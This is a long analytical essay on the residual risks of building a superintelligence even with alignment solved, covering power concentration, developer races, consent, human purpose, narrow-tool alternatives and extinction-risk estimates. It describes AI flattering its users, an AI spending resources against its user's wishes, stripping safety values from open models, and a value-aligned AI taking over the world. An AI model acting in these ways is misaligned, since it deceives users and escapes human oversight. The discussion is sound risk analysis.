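Suppose the economy grows tenfold while labour's share of income falls from 60% to nothing. People who lived entirely on wages now earn nothing. Income from capital rises from 40% to 1,000% of the old economy, so people who lived on investments have 25 times their previous income. A 10% tax on this income, divided equally, would give everyone today's average income. Nobody has to be poor, but former workers depend entirely on the willingness of owners and governments to share.

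Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a few people, and he can't see how those last few would lose it. The leaders of the main AI companies and countries would number in the dozens, and with alignment solved, each could ask an honest superintelligence where things were heading. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than if they met only once. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

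This convincingly answers the claim that nobody would be left in charge, but it should not reassure the rest of the population much. If a few dozen people control everything permanently, and nobody else can influence them, humanity may still have lost most of its potential.

Davidson adds that a slow process leaves time to respond, with AI's help. But the process may not be slow by the standards of human institutions. Forethought expects AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and calculates that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that he and his colleagues would have chosen a far riskier course if they had had only a day to decide. Parliaments would have to rewrite tax and labour law at a similar pace.

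Davidson also tries to build the best case against his own view. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting AI for particular customers. Customers like systems that flatter them and don't mention unpleasant facts, so firms sell those. People come to believe whatever justifies what makes them money, such as that an AI is entitled to spend resources on its own projects, or that nothing twenty years away matters. Those who disagree use AI less and fall behind.

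Even a modest disadvantage in returns would greatly reduce cautious people's share of wealth over time. Say that they own half of all wealth and earn 5% a year on it, while the other half earns 8%. After fifty years the cautious are more than eleven times richer, but their share has fallen to about a fifth. After a century it is below 6%. Solving alignment would stop an AI from spending money on pointless projects against its user's wishes, but it wouldn't stop an AI from flattering a user who wants to be flattered, because that AI is doing what its operator wants.

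Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the people in these scenarios hardly fight back: each loss of influence leads to the next, and no movement arises to reverse the trend. He argues that people have historically shaped new technologies as well as being shaped by them, and that what they do depends on what they believe is coming. Just as customers who think a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, a public that expects to become powerless could turn against AI well before that happens.

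That seems right about the early stages, when workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders, but people will have lost those powers later. Jedlička himself expects that the approach of advanced AI could set off major social conflict, which can itself be a catastrophe.

There is also little evidence for the argument. A LessWrong commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, but gave the paper some credit for discussing rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. These states are probably the closest thing to a test of the theory, and their outcomes vary. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the dependence on citizens that helped create them. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, so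 it doesn't show what would happen if a country didn't need them at all.

### Racing past a known solution

Knowing how to align a superintelligence only helps if its developer does the work, and a developer could skip it even if alignment turns out to be easy.

People who debate how hard alignment is sometimes compare the easy end of the range to building a steam engine. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot didn't build a steam-powered vehicle until 1769. Pumps hadn't needed brakes, and Cugnot's vehicle had none. He is said to have driven it into a wall. Engineers can learn from a crash like that, but the makers of a superintelligence can't if their first serious mistake kills everyone. A method that worked on the last system may fail on the next because of problems that a few months of tinkering would have fixed. Strictly speaking, alignment wouldn't then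 be solved for the new system, but a developer under pressure could easily think it was.

It may seem that no developer would take such a risk, since the developer would die too. A factory owner who pollutes a river can live upstream. But the fear of losing to a rival can make the gamble look sensible. Suppose a company that skips the work is certain to win the race but runs a 10% risk of killing everyone. If it does the work, that risk goes away, but there is a 50% chance that a rival overtakes it, and the rival will skip the work. Give extinction a value of 0, winning safely a value of 1, and a world in which the rival wins and nobody dies a value of v. Then

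skipping the work = 0.9

doing the work = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × v

Skipping is better for the company whenever v is less than about 0.89. So if its managers think a victory for the rival would be even 12% worse than a victory for their company, they will risk everyone's lives, including their own.

Suppose the work is quick, so that the chance of being overtaken is only 10%. Doing it is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × v, which is more than 0.9 as long as v is above zero, so the company does the work even if it strongly dislikes its rival. Research that makes a known method faster to apply could therefore save lives, as could a treaty that slows everyone down.

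Whether this danger belongs in the remaining transition risk, k, depends on what "solved" means. If it means that every superintelligence anyone builds is aligned, the danger is zero by definition. If it means only that somebody has found out how to align one, k has to include the chance that others build one without using that method.

### What value alignment would change

Intent alignment does not stop Herd's attacker or Dr Reeves, because in both cases the AI is doing as it is told. It also allows power to concentrate gradually. A value-aligned system would refuse to help with the attack or the coup, and it would tell people that they were losing influence.

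For this to work, every sufficiently powerful system must be value-aligned. A commenter on Herd's post observes that people can now remove the good values from an AI model whose inner workings are public without making it much less capable. If that stays true, proliferation remains dangerous, because the worst owner will remove those values. Value-aligned systems might defend everyone else, but only if defence is possible.

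Companies can also undo the protection themselves by making "helpful-only" models, which follow any instruction, for internal use. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* suggests never making them, and another participant agrees that companies could plausibly manage without them. That precaution doesn't help if the developer is planning the coup. Herd thinks people in charge of AI would choose to make it obey them even if value alignment were just as easy.

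One answer is to make good values impossible to remove. This would stop people from turning the system into a tool for a coup, but also from correcting it if its makers chose the wrong values or described them badly. A commenter on Herd's post is more hopeful about intent alignment for this reason. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* agrees and adds that a value-aligned superintelligence would probably have to take over the world to put its values into practice, since many people would always disagree with them. There may be partial solutions, such as requiring many people's consent to any change, but giving more people the ability to change a system's values makes it easier for the wrong people to do so.

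Gradual disempowerment would be less likely if all AI systems cared about people in general, because they would not want people to be pushed aside. If only some did, businesses and governments using less scrupulous systems might outcompete the rest. Some defenders of the argument doubt that even a perfectly loyal AI representative for each person would be enough to prevent it. That is harder to believe, since people with honest and very capable advisers should be able to spot the problem and organise against it, provided they still have some power to act.

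Value alignment could make racing worse. It is probably harder to achieve than obedience, so it would probably take longer, and a developer afraid of losing a few months will be more tempted to leave it out.

### Estimates of the remaining risk

Most estimates of the risk from AI don't separate these dangers from misalignment. An exception is an entry in a 2023 essay contest held by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It estimates that if AGI is built by 2070, the chance of a resulting existential catastrophe is about 12%. Half of that risk comes from loss of control over AI, and the other half, about 6 percentage points, comes from events such as AI-assisted pandemics, nuclear war and lasting totalitarian rule.

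They started with Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters there gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. Multiplying these gives about a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe. They divided this by 65%, their figure for the chance of AGI by 2070, and got a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe in a world where AGI arrives by then.

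Next they drew up a tree of scenarios, which branched according to how fierce the competition was, how fast AI improved, whether one system dominated, and whether AI was aligned. For each scenario they estimated how often the catastrophe would involve loss of control and how often humanity would never recover. Taken together, 23% of the catastrophes were permanent and happened without loss of control:

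0.26 × 0.23 ≈ 6%

Most of these inputs are guesses, which the paper says were not tested thoroughly for lack of time. Dividing by 65% also assumes that AI causes no catastrophe in worlds where AGI comes after 2070 or never. The 6% is not an estimate for a world in which alignment is solved. AI is misaligned in 64% of the scenarios, weighted by probability, and the total includes some catastrophes that happen in those scenarios even though people keep control. Solving alignment might lower the risk, or it might raise it, because people who trust their AI will give it more weapons and authority.

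The other figures are rougher still. Davidson gives only a ratio of ten, so a 5% chance of extreme concentration of power would imply a 0.5% chance of everyone losing power despite solved alignment. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call coups comparable in importance to AI takeover, which is a judgement about priorities rather than a probability. One person who makes the steam-engine argument gives an off-the-cuff estimate of a 10% chance of extinction from misaligned AI, even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence.

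With k at 6% and d at 10%, as in the first example, building would be the better choice even if it led to a future 4% worse than the one without superintelligence. Adding the 10% guess for misalignment that slips through would raise k to about 15%, and the future with superintelligence would then have to be about 6% better for building to remain the better choice. Neither requirement is very demanding if superintelligence brings anything like the benefits its supporters expect. But no one has good evidence for any of these guesses, and a modest change in them is enough to change whether building raises or lowers humanity's chance of survival.

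## The case against building even an aligned superintelligence

Some people would object to a superintelligence even if it reliably did what its operators wanted. They say that nobody has the right to build one without asking everyone else, that life would lose much of its point if machines did everything better, or that narrower AI could supply most of the benefits. People who prioritize preventing suffering also worry about how much of it a vast future might contain.

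### Consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver at a rising drawbridge who offers to jump the gap. The jump would save the family in the back five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse. But the driver at least asked them, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked almost none of the eight billion people his products might endanger.

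A superintelligence could bring far more than a five-minute saving, so the gamble might be worth taking. But that doesn't settle who may take it, since even a surgeon who is sure an operation would save her patient needs his permission.

The medical rule of informed consent is hard to extend to the whole world. If each person on Earth could refuse a superintelligence, a single refusal would stop it, and the same rule would have stopped railways and power stations. Häggström accepts that such a veto would halt technological progress. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom he cites, thinks anything weaker isn't informed consent, because people couldn't opt out.

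Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent instead. In the 2025 paper, this means elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In *Full speed ahead*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". The second demand is much harder to meet. The leading AI companies are American, so an American election could approve superintelligence, but about 96% of humanity would have no vote in it. No existing institution could hold a worldwide referendum, and people living under dictatorships couldn't vote freely in one.

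Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a Future of Life Institute poll of Americans in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, since the 95% would include anyone who was undecided and anyone who wants fast development with a few rules. The poll is also weak evidence of how people view an aligned superintelligence, because the 64% endorsed a condition that solving alignment might go a long way towards meeting.

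Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper on timing never mentions consent. When a reader made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but that someone can still work out the risks and benefits to help him choose. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's question of whether anybody will put the choice to the patient. Bostrom expects that the decision will probably not be made by the most legitimate process, and he is more interested in how people might influence the process that does decide.

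### Whether consent matters when the risk is small

Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that people impose risks on one another all the time without asking. A driver may run somebody over on the way to work, and a person with flu may pass it on in conversation.

Häggström agrees that some risks are too small to worry about. He wouldn't object to a one in 10³⁰ chance that a new AI model ends civilisation, since he thinks he runs a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street. A one in a million chance is less clearly acceptable. It amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, although he doubts that anyone should rely on expected values alone when probabilities are so small.

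The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI their "Faust parameter". His own is 2%, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own figure but warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

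Driving also differs from launching a superintelligence in ways that matter for consent. Drivers expose one another to similar risks, get similar benefits, and can vote to change the traffic laws, and no driver can kill everyone. Rough estimates suggest that the remaining transition risk is several per cent. Decker's examples show that people may impose some risks without permission, but they don't justify imposing one that large on the whole world. If the risk fell to one in a million, this part of Häggström's argument would be much weaker.

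He has another argument that doesn't depend on catastrophe. Even if everything goes to plan, he expects advanced AI to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks it would be unjust to do this to people without asking them. If a company demolished a town to build its residents better houses, they might end up happier, but they would still have a right to complain.

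Public consent matters most before decisions that can't be reversed, and building superintelligence may be such a decision. Nobody voted on the steam engine or the internet, but governments passed laws as problems appeared. That might not be possible with superintelligence, because whoever controls it could lock in new arrangements before anyone else had a say.

### People who would have said yes

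Refusing to build a superintelligence also affects people who never agreed to the refusal. A woman with an incurable cancer might vote to build one, lose to the majority, and die a year later of a disease that it might have cured. The old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, but they could lose the vote to healthier and richer people. Bostrom adds that the case for an early launch is stronger on ethical views that give extra weight to the interests of the worst off.

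Old people are not necessarily ready to die. Bostrom cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up in return for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most, and the people who made decisions for them underestimated their reluctance. But what a person wants may not be in her own interest. Bostrom gives the example of an old person who would accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild.

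One reply to the woman with cancer is that not building a superintelligence fails to help her, while building one might kill other people. Doctors sometimes let dying patients try experimental drugs, but those patients risk only their own lives, and she can't try a superintelligence without putting others at risk. This is a good reason to give the objectors' refusal more weight than her request. It is a weaker defence of a ban, because a ban also stops people who are willing to help her.

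If organising a vote on whether to build superintelligence delayed a successful launch by two years, about 124 million people would die in the meantime at the present rate, including some who would otherwise have lived to benefit. That doesn't settle the matter, since a badly informed vote would be worth little and informing voters takes time. But the consent argument only supports asking people, including the gravely ill, and isn't a reason for them to vote either way. If building and banning each required unanimous agreement, both would be wrong because neither would get it, yet humanity has to do one or the other.

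### Purpose

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, describes superhuman general AI as a second intelligent species on Earth. He allows that it might treat people well, but thinks "the future would belong to it, not us". He assumes people couldn't control such a system, which would be false if they had solved intent alignment. But people could remain in control and still find they had nothing important left to do.

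Suppose a scientist has spent twenty years looking for a treatment for a disease, and a superintelligence finds one in a week. She should be delighted, because she wanted the patients to recover. She might move on to another disease, but the superintelligence will cure that one sooner without her help. Eventually she can do medical research only as a hobby, and the same is true of everyone who used to build bridges, write laws or run a charity.

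According to Häggström's summary, Bostrom argues in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia* that human life can remain meaningful even in a world without scarcity or work. Häggström suspects that most readers will react to the futures in the book with "yuck".

Many activities people enjoy keep their value even though something else could do them better, which supports Bostrom's view. People still play chess, though computers have beaten the best players for decades, and they run marathons, though a car would cover the distance faster. A girl in a school play wants her father in the audience, and a machine that paid closer attention would not replace him.

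In medicine, by contrast, a doctor who insists on treating patients herself when a machine would treat them better is harming them for the sake of her own fulfilment. So the loss of being needed is real, but it falls on activities that people value for their results, which they still get. Some, but not all, people who retire early or inherit a fortune live well without being needed. But they live among people whose work still matters, so they are only weak evidence about a world where nobody's work does.

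Preserving human purpose is a poor reason to refuse any particular benefit of AI. Nobody would leave a disease uncured so that scientists could keep looking for the cure. The more plausible objection is to the combined effect, because someone could be right to accept each benefit and still regret a world in which people no longer do anything that matters much.

This regret would have to be very large to outweigh a very long life. If life after a successful launch were only half as good, 1,400 years of it would still be worth 700 years at today's quality, compared with the 40 years the average person has left. But if the medicine extended those 40 years only to 60, the 60 years would be worth 30 at today's quality, and people would be better off without the superintelligence.

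An aligned superintelligence could also leave some things for people to do. A value-aligned one would do so if that was better for people, and the owners of an intent-aligned one could ask it for cures but not for novels. This might work for art, but it would be harder in business or politics, where anyone who turns down the help may lose to someone who accepts it. Some activities would also change even if the superintelligence didn't intervene, just as climbing a mountain feels less serious with a rescue helicopter overhead.

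A reader of Bostrom's paper added that people may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answers that AI could explain the world to them, and that most devices are already black boxes to most of their users. He is probably right that a superintelligence would be a very good teacher, but understanding the world wouldn't give people control over it, so his answer doesn't address the objection to losing control.

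### Tools instead of a superintelligence

Aguirre thinks humanity could have most of what it wants from AI without giving up control. He describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of autonomy (the ability to act independently), generality (breadth and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). A program that plays Go better than any person is highly intelligent but useless at anything else. A system that answers questions about everything but acts only when asked has generality without much autonomy. Aguirre would allow both, but not systems that have all three properties at or above the level of the most capable people.

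To enforce this, he proposes legal limits on the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, with security features in the chips. Developers who combined the three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while those who built more limited systems would get legal protection. He expects the permitted tools to revolutionise medicine and speed up science, and thinks people could join several into larger systems that humans still oversee.

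The boundary between tools and autonomous agents would be difficult to police. Even if a tool could give excellent advice on any subject but never acted, someone could write a short program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer. The two together would have a great deal of autonomy. Regulators would therefore have to watch how people use and combine tools as well as what companies build.

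Microsoft has proposed something between Aguirre's tools and a full superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes AI that far exceeds people in particular fields but has limited autonomy. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, says this could deliver "almost all the benefits" while avoiding the most extreme risks. He admits he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could control an unrestricted superintelligence. He also writes that being contained, value-aligned and safe is not enough, and he wants to leave room for people to keep "improving, engaging and trying".

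Suleyman's main example is medical diagnosis. He reports that a Microsoft system solved 85% of the diagnostic puzzles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20% at best. He also hopes to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, get things done and feel supported. That sounds much less specialized than the diagnostic system, which suggests that companies will find it hard to stay within narrow fields when customers want help with everything.

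How good the tools need to be depends on the risks. Suppose they delivered 90% of the value of a future with an aligned superintelligence. If the remaining transition risk were 20%, not building superintelligence would be better as long as the background risk over the period stayed below about 11%, since 0.9 × 0.89 is about 0.8. But if the transition risk were 6%, building would be better even if the world with tools were perfectly safe, because 0.94 is more than 0.9. So if alignment is solved and little other risk remains, tools that deliver "almost all the benefits" may not be good enough to make not building the better choice.

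### Whether tools could cure ageing

Curing ageing is harder than solving diagnostic puzzles that somebody has already answered, because nobody knows how to make an old body young again. The work would probably draw on genetics, immunology and chemistry at once. Separate tools could suggest drugs, predict their side effects and design the trials, while human scientists decided what to try next.

Human oversight might not slow this research down much. Testing whether a drug extends the lives of mice can take three years, so a committee that spends two weeks approving the experiment adds little more than 1%. In mathematics, where a machine might need only minutes for each step, waiting for the same committee's approval would take up nearly all the time. The greater danger is that the solution may depend on an idea that neither the scientists nor their tools would ever have.

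Bostrom accepts that narrower AI might produce anti-ageing therapies, and even a partial cure could change his calculation. He says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching a superintelligence. At a yearly death risk of 1 in 40, about 71% of people would die during a 50-year wait. If that risk fell by 90% after five years, about 21% would.

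This is a strong reason to try tools first, although it offers little to a person with six months to live. It doesn't show that humanity should never build a superintelligence. Bostrom argues that even if people stopped dying altogether, launching one eventually could still be best, because it might make their lives much better.

### Whether tools could guard against new threats

Tools look most useful against known dangers. Engineers can build one system to detect a particular kind of cyberattack or another to design vaccines for a family of viruses. A danger that nobody has thought of would call for a system that can work on unfamiliar problems. Aguirre's scheme permits such a system if its autonomy is low enough, so defenders could still respond to new dangers, but more slowly. That delay could matter a great deal if an attacker let AI act freely while the defenders waited for people to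 approve each step.

However, if the restrictions held, attackers wouldn't have a superintelligence either, so the defenders' tools would only have to counter what attackers could do with similar tools. Even this might be difficult. Bostrom warns that specialised AI could spread the ability to make new and deadlier biological weapons before anyone has built a general system.

The restrictions might also fail. Suleyman acknowledges that less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and says that companies and governments would have to cooperate to prevent this. A world that relied on tools would need that cooperation as long as it wanted to avoid superintelligence, and one secret project could end it. Aguirre is more hopeful because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments can monitor the supply. That would help as long as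 a dangerous system needs large numbers of those chips.

### The *Statement on Superintelligence*

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories of the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* were the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last at least until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and the results controllable, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. These conditions suggest that the statement does not seek a permanent ban.

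Some prominent signatories have a temporary ban in mind. In the announcement Hardin wrote, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, talks about what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Aguirre also leaves open building more powerful systems later, if humanity as a whole decides to and has first learned how to do it safely.

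Others seem to object to superintelligence itself. The actor Stephen Fry says it would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists could never honestly reach the required consensus. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks it would probably break the "operating system" of civilisation and calls it completely unnecessary. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls it immoral as well as dangerous. Readers can't tell from a signature on the statement which of these views a person holds.

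Solving alignment might not satisfy even the first group. Bengio wants systems that are incapable of harming people, "whether through misalignment or malicious use". Intent alignment wouldn't ensure that. Value alignment might, but scientists could reasonably doubt that anyone controlled a system whose values nobody could change.

The statement doesn't name anyone to decide when its conditions have been met, so a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone choosing that outcome. Bostrom thinks this is most likely under a strictly enforced international agreement, which would leave no country where development could continue, or after a political campaign that made the idea of superintelligence shameful. The woman with cancer could then rightly question whether anyone had consented to a permanent ban.

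## How dangerous the world is without superintelligence

Several calculations so far have assumed a background risk of one in a thousand per year. That figure was only an illustration, but it is close to what the best-known set of estimates implies. Other forecasters' estimates are about ten times lower. Most of the disagreement is about unprecedented weapons and accidents, for which there is much less evidence than for some other dangers.

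### Natural risk

Adding up the risks from known natural dangers, such as asteroids, volcanoes and diseases, would miss any dangers that nobody has discovered. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids this problem by estimating how high the total risk of extinction from natural causes could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years.

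If the yearly chance of extinction is μ and stays constant, the chance of surviving t years is

e^(−μt)

If the yearly risk of natural extinction were 1 in 10,000, a species would have roughly a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years, as ours has, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10%, which is unlikely but plausible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore say with modest confidence that the natural risk is below 1 in 87,000 a year, and with near certainty that it is below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the first limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 9,000 per century.

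Only survivors can study their own fossil record, so a long record might just reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the lucky survivors of a very dangerous world would usually find a short record. If species typically died out after a thousand years but needed a million years, on average, to develop science, the few that developed it in time would have to do so unusually early. This survivorship bias is severe only if science could not arise early. Archaeology gives some reason to think it could, since people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour spread through Europe.

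The limits also fit the record of other species. *Homo erectus*, for instance, lasted over 1.7 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen about every 17,000 years, a rate that would exceed the limits if each one could kill everyone. But the most severe eruption of the past two million years was 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

This reasoning doesn't cover dangers our ancestors didn't face. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years, and by the same method, our survival over that time rules out only yearly risks above about 3%. Modern conditions can also make natural dangers worse, because travellers spread diseases and a government might mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack.

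Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think humanity probably faces a greater risk of extinction from human-made causes than from natural ones. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from all natural causes combined. The one in a thousand figure is an assumption, and 1962 was not a typical year.

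### Ord's estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord, who helped to write the study of natural risk, estimates the human-made dangers as well in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He gives these chances of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years:

| Source of risk | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
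| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |

Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. His estimates for the risks other than unaligned AI add up to about 9%, or a little under 0.1% a year.

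Engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and "other" risks account for about 96% of that 9%. The dangers with the most evidence, such as nuclear war and climate change, contribute only about 0.3 percentage points. Ord is right not to put unforeseen risks at zero, since hardly anyone a century ago could have predicted nuclear weapons. But it is hard to see what evidence could show that their probability is 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 300.

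The 9% is also an imperfect estimate of background risk, because Ord was forecasting a century in which superintelligence may well arrive. An aligned superintelligence might prevent some of the later pandemics, which would make a century without it more dangerous than the table suggests. But a race to build superintelligence might make war more likely, so a world that gave up the race could be safer than the table suggests.

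### What forecasters expect

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risk, with prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants: experts on particular dangers, and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. Williams, who wrote a follow-up with the institute, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters.

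The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Subtracting these leaves about 3% and 0.6% for everything else, although medians from separate questions needn't add up. The two groups differed most, proportionally, on engineered diseases, where the experts' median was 1% and the superforecasters' was 0.01%. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is higher than either, partly because he also counts a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

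The organisers hoped that the experts and superforecasters would agree once they had talked, but in most categories they didn't, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The extinction tournament*. One possible reason is that people who already think a danger is serious are more likely to spend their careers studying it, which would raise the experts' estimates. Superforecasters tend to start from how often something has happened before, and human extinction never has. That habit works well for elections but may mislead them about new weapons. People also get little practice at telling a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance, and nobody can check these forecasts until 2100.

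Short-term results don't settle who is right. On the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts gave a 21.4% probability to the result AI achieved on a test of mathematics problems, while the superforecasters gave it 9.3%. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' views on AI somewhat less weight, but it is weak evidence about whether a virus could kill everyone.

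### Doubts about engineered pandemics

Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, looks in Ord's chapter for an argument that supports the 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics and concludes that there isn't one.

Ord himself points out that past plagues killed between a quarter and half of the people in some regions without causing a whole continent to collapse. Thorstad adds that disease has caused only one confirmed extinction of a mammal, a rat on Christmas Island. Ord worries about diseases that people might make. He cites the virologist Ron Fouchier, who passed a strain of bird flu through ferrets until it could spread between mammals. But a thousand-page report that the American government commissioned on this kind of research models at most 80 million deaths, or about 1% of humanity. Changing one property of a virus often weakens another, and none of the ferrets that caught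 Fouchier's altered virus through the air died. The virus also seemed to spread less well than the 2009 pandemic flu.

Governments have not managed to build anything close to a doomsday virus. The Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists on biological weapons and reportedly stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox. Yet Thorstad quotes a specialist who thinks the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even one battle. Ord suggests that states might try to deter attacks by building a virus that threatens all of humanity. Thorstad replies that they already have nuclear weapons, which they can aim at specific targets. A virus would also be hard to use as a threat, because proving it exists might reveal enough for rivals to develop a vaccine.

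Terrorists have fewer resources. Ord's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 22 people with nerve agents and tried unsuccessfully to weaponise anthrax. Thorstad denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity. Even if it did, that would not show that it was able to.

Extinction is also much harder to cause than an enormous death toll. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in the wide range of environments where people live. If 7,000 survivors were enough to rebuild the population, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people. Ebola, at its worst, kills about 90% of those it infects. A disease capable of causing extinction would have to spread widely before anyone noticed and leave no group with natural resistance. A single country that kept it out could prevent extinction. Anyone making such a disease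 would also need to test it on many people, which would be hard to hide.

These doubts can change the estimate a lot. Suppose extinction requires that such a disease is possible, people learn how to make it, someone releases it, public health measures fail, and medicine fails too. If each of these five steps has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of extinction is about 3%, close to Ord's figure. If each has a 20% chance, it is about 0.03%. Moderate disagreement about each step can therefore lead to a hundredfold disagreement about the risk.

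A commenter on Thorstad's post replies that biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than biology today, and that nobody should expect evidence of this before it happens. This answers the argument from the Soviet programme well, because its scientists couldn't design genomes on a computer. Listing too many steps can also make almost anything look unlikely. For example, an attacker might release several diseases at once, so a response that stopped one would fail against another.

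The critics have shown that Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics has very little support, and the difficulty of killing everyone is a reason to lower it, but neither point establishes by how much. Even if the risk were 1 in 3,000, Ord's estimates for risks other than AI would still add up to almost 6%. Nearly all of that comes from the rows for unforeseen and "other" risks, which are even harder to defend than the pandemic estimate but also harder to refute.

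### AI that already exists

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it gives people power and lowers the barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not it ever escapes control. Even without superintelligence, weaker AI can lower some of those barriers. For example, a model that can help a student with laboratory methods might also help someone make a weapon.

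Suppose a thousand people have the skill to make a dangerous disease, and each has a one in a million chance of trying in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt is about 0.1% a year. If AI gives the same ability to 100,000 equally trustworthy people, the chance rises to about 9.5%. Most attempts would probably fail, and even a successful one would be very unlikely to cause extinction. But the number of capable people can grow quickly even if the number of murderous people stays the same.

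Developers can train AI to refuse such requests, and AI can also help defenders. Still, estimates made before recent AI progress may understate the danger, because forecasters who underestimated that progress may also have underestimated what people would do with AI. Ord published his in 2020, and the tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Ord's row for unaligned AI doesn't cover this, because a terrorist who gets AI's help with a virus is causing an engineered pandemic. Some of the risk in that row might also remain without superintelligence. *Charting the precipice*, a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, points out that an AI system could plan and work against humanity without being superintelligent. Solving alignment would remove much of this danger if developers applied the solution to weaker systems too.

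### How the risk accumulates

If we assume that the yearly risk p never changes, the total risk over t years is 1 − (1 − p)^t. The table applies this formula to the estimates above, with the tournament forecasts spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100.

| Estimate, leaving out AI | Per year | In a century | In a thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes only, from the record of *Homo* | at most 0.0001% | at most 0.01% | at most 0.1% |
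| Median superforecaster | 0.008% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Median expert | 0.04% | 4% | 32% |
| Ord | 0.09% | 9% | 61% |
| Figure used in earlier examples | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |

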